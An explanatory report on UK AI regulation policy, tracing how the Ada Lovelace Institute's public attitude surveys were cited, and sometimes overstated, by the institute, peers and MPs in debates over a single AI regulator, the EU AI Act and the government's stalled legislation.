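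On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper setting out its proposed policy on AI. Unlike the EU, Britain would have no new AI law or regulator, according to Inside Privacy's *UK government adopts a pro innovation approach to AI regulation*, a lawyers' summary. Existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would deal with AI in their own fields. The government's main reason was that regulating too early could place undue burdens on businesses, the law firm Walker Morris (2023) reported.

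The fullest defence of this policy is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responded to a public consultation. Regulators were to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest a decision. Respondents to wave one had wanted much the same things. The dispute was over whether the principles should have legal force and who should enforce them.

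DSIT wanted to avoid blanket rules that ignored how a system was used. It argued that legislating before the government understood the risks would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers, and that principles without legal force would be easier to revise while regulators gained experience. But it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, and accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation. It also made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems.

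The consultation drew 409 written responses. Most respondents favoured the legal duty, about a third wanted further legal measures, and some called for a new AI regulator. Most also said that people harmed by AI lacked adequate routes to redress. Respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but their answers on redress are consistent with the survey's first wave, in which 59% wanted procedures for appealing to a human.

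DSIT's reasons were about timing and flexibility, and a survey provides little evidence on either. The 2023 survey could show that laws would make people more comfortable with AI, but not whether officials knew enough yet to write good ones.

### How the Ada Lovelace Institute used wave one

The Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the white paper in July 2023 with *Regulating AI in the UK*, which draws on desk research, two expert roundtables, a legal analysis by the law firm AWO, and the first wave of the survey. The report gives the survey's main figures correctly, including the 62% who favoured laws, and describes an independent regulator as the body people "most commonly choose", chosen by 41%.

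The report mistakenly describes wave one, which left out Northern Ireland, as a survey of UK attitudes. It also lists welfare decisions among the uses of AI that worry most people, but only 44% said they were concerned about that use when asked directly.

The report's 18 recommendations do not include creating a single AI regulator, although a month earlier the two institutes had advised policymakers to consider an independent regulatory body. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a legal duty to have regard to the government's principles, more money for existing regulators and perhaps a common set of powers for them. It also wanted mandatory reporting by developers of large general-purpose models, and suggested exploring an ombudsman to help people affected by AI. The ombudsman fits the survey's finding on appeals better than its finding on a regulator. The institute's shorter briefing repeats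 the 18 recommendations and cites wave one of the survey in a footnote.

Before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three researchers at the institute returned to the survey in *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023). They accurately report that more people chose an independent regulator than any other body, but they describe the regulator as "best placed" to ensure safety, whereas respondents had said who should be most responsible for it.

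The same review finds consistent demand for regulation that is independent and has "teeth". Wave one is evidence of the demand for independence, but the evidence on "teeth" comes from other research. Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a panel the institute convened to discuss technologies such as facial recognition, wanted an independent body and penalties in proportion to the offence. A citizens' jury on the use of data in a pandemic also wanted an independent body, with members of the public on it. Both groups studied their subject in depth, but neither considered AI as a whole.

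Field Reid and colleagues discuss explanations more carefully than the main report on wave one did. They note that most people ranked an explanation or a human decision above accuracy, but add that this preference depends on the context, including how serious the consequences are and whether the person can act on what they learn.

### What politicians have cited

In 2023, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have set up an AI Authority. It was a private member's bill, so it did not come from the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), which republishes the official record, Holmes told peers that the authority would look across the existing regulators, judge whether they could cope with AI, and find the gaps between them. He said he did not want a huge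 regulator that did everything.

Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records that Holmes praised a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute as evidence of those gaps. His example was a job applicant who is rejected by an AI system and has nowhere to complain. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, quoted the institute's criticism that the government's approach was "all eyes, no hands". Both were using the institute's policy work. Holmes did not mention the survey in his opening speech, even though its figures would have supported his case.

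The bill reached its third reading in May 2024. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied by describing the government's own progress, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces his reply. The bill did not become law.

By November 2025, Holmes was citing a figure from wave two. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025), he tells the Lords that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI "were it specifically regulated", and asks for a bill covering the whole economy. The figure is correct, and "specifically" is defensible because the survey option concerned rules for AI, but the option did not specify whether those rules should come in one law or several.

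Three weeks later, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds used the same figure, saying that 72% would be more comfortable if AI was "properly regulated" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That wording implies that existing rules are inadequate, which respondents were not asked to judge. The politicians added the extra words themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for wave two, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), says only that laws and regulation would increase people's comfort. It dates the earlier 62% to 2023, the year of publication, although people gave those answers in late 2022.

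From early 2026, the figure usually cited was 89%, from the institute's December 2025 poll. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites it as public support for an independent regulator, directly after describing Holmes's AI Authority. But the authority would mainly coordinate other regulators, whereas CIR Magazine had described the poll's regulator as having enforcement powers. The 2024 version of the bill did allow later regulations to create offences and fines, so the authority might have gained such powers. Even so, people who want a regulator with enforcement powers may not support one that mainly coordinates others.

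In June 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. He added that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The second figure is smaller but more useful to his argument, because that question included a trade-off. It is not a majority, but it is well above the 38% who took the opposite view.

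The loosest version of the claim appeared in July in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). In it, a peer who, like Clement-Jones, advises the law firm DLA Piper asks whether Britain will follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards, which "nine in 10" of the public "clearly want". The peer gives no source. The figure probably comes from the December 2025 poll, but that poll was about independent regulation, not mandatory standards.

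None of these five statements uses the 41% from wave one or the 58% from wave two, the two figures from questions that offered a regulator as one option among several bodies. There is also little sign that the higher figures influenced the government. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not discuss the 89% in her main reply in June, and the answer to the "nine in 10" question in July was about infrastructure, skills and the merits of regulating by context.

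The institute also reaches Parliament more directly. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, was a witness for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The invitation to give evidence suggests that the committee values the institute's expertise, but it does not show that the survey influenced the committee's views.

### The same evidence, different aims

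The Ada Lovelace Institute uses its surveys to argue for binding rules. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reported that after wave two, the institute's associate director, Octavia Field Reid, contrasted the results with the government's failure to legislate. When the December 2025 poll came out, her colleague Nuala Polo told CIR Magazine that people who don't trust the government to protect them are less likely to adopt new technology.

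Polo's argument should appeal to people who mainly want Britain to use more AI. In the Commons, Dodds welcomed the government's plans to spread AI and said that regulation and adoption were linked. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has also used findings on public attitudes to argue for building trust so that adoption can go faster.

The government agrees with the institute that trust matters. In 2024 DSIT wrote that Britain needed trustworthy AI and public adoption, and proposed to win confidence through technical standards and assurance, which means testing and checking AI systems. They disagree over whether these tools are enough without new law. The surveys give the institute some support, since a majority in both waves chose laws and regulations as something that would make them more comfortable with AI. This does not show that regulation would increase adoption, because people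 may use a technology every day despite feeling uneasy about it, or feel reassured and still have no need for it.

### One regulator or many?

One argument for a single regulator is consistency. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, told peers in June 2026 that lawyers face the same problems with AI as everyone else, including bias, confidentiality and copyright. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted where necessary for each sector, and preferably one regulator. Holmes pointed out that a citizen may encounter AI in health care, education, tax and benefits, and asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator.

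In the 2024 debate, Lord Young of Cookham listed four bodies with responsibilities for English education: a government department, a schools inspectorate, an exams regulator and a universities regulator. He asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home. Lord Empey said that few people have the necessary expertise, and that a regulator with too much else on its agenda would produce feeble results.

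Opponents doubt that a single AI regulator could know enough about every sector. In the June debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Markham said it would be impossible for one regulator to act across business, health, education, defence and the media. Lloyd argued that existing regulators already understand their sectors, and that a separate AI regulator could duplicate their work in legal services.

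Other objections are about the amount of regulation. Baroness Stowell opposed Holmes's proposed authority in 2024 and feared that extensive rules would protect the largest technology companies from competition. Lord Young of Acton said in 2026 that big firms can afford compliance departments while start-ups can't. Strict rules would favour large firms in this way whether one body or 20 enforced them.

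Some proposals fall between the two positions. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. That could satisfy many of the people who ticked "laws and regulations" in the surveys. Lord Tarassenko, who was more concerned with independence, proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent body in law, because a future government could otherwise close it or change its purpose overnight. The survey results are more relevant to his proposal than to the number of regulators, since "independent" was one of the few details about the body in the wave one option.

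Baroness Harding wanted a commission on AI like the Warnock committee, which considered human embryology in the 1980s, followed by detailed government papers and then legislation. Her reason was that AI raises moral, social and economic questions that need long public discussion. This also suggests that polls alone cannot settle those questions, though she was not criticising polls.

Field Reid and colleagues at the institute make a related argument that surveys are useful for measuring opinion across a population but can give participants little influence, and that complex or contested subjects need deeper engagement. Of the studies they reviewed, 14 were surveys and nine were deliberative processes such as citizens' juries. Their argument is a good reason not to design a regulator by poll. Ministers can't learn from a tick beside "independent regulator" whether the body should license AI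 models, investigate complaints or supervise other regulators.

### The EU and the right to an explanation

The survey has little connection with EU law. The Ada Lovelace Institute tried to influence the EU's AI Act, and its main briefing made 18 recommendations for strengthening it. However, the Institute dates that briefing to 2022, before the survey's first wave had produced results. The survey also had no respondents in the EU, so it would have been weak evidence of what EU citizens wanted. Agreement between its findings and parts of the AI Act is therefore not evidence that the survey influenced the Act.

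In the British debate, the EU serves mainly as a comparison. Baroness Uddin cited the AI Act in June 2026 as an example of more decisive action, while Lord Young of Acton said the EU put safety too far ahead of liberty and innovation.

The act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This is closest to the wave one answer that explanations should come first in some circumstances, and would give people who always wanted an explanation less than they asked for.

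UK law puts more weight than EU law on the right to challenge a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it requires organisations to tell people about such decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. These safeguards largely match the wish for appeals to a human. Neither UK nor EU law satisfies people who wanted humans to make every decision.

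### Where the UK's plans stand

In the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, the new Labour government said it would place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Wave one was not direct evidence for this promise, because its questions did not cover such models. In November 2025 Lloyd could not say when a bill would appear, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

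It did announce a regulating for growth bill, which would let companies in any sector test new products in sandboxes, which are trials supervised by a regulator. Clement-Jones warned that a successful trial could lead ministers to permanently lift existing legal requirements. The bill's emphasis therefore differs greatly from what people asked for in the surveys, although Lloyd presented it as proof that regulation and growth can go together.

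Harper pressed Lloyd to explain why the government had dropped its promise. She replied that AI has many uses and that sector regulators know the risks in their own fields, so the government prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use. This is a reasonable argument for leaving hospital software to a medical regulator, but not for exempting developers of general-purpose models from binding rules, since one model may be used in every sector. The Labour peer Lord Watson made this objection in the same debate, saying the most serious risks arise during development.

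In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. It also relies on the AI Security Institute, which by June had tested more than 30 models and persuaded companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. But as a peer pointed out in July, the institute has no power to make companies cooperate.

According to Westminster Brief, the minister said in that debate that the government would legislate if it found gaps, and that regulation suited to each context remained the best approach. The minister gave no date for an AI bill and did not propose a new regulator. When another peer asked whether the new prime minister supported this policy, the minister did not say.
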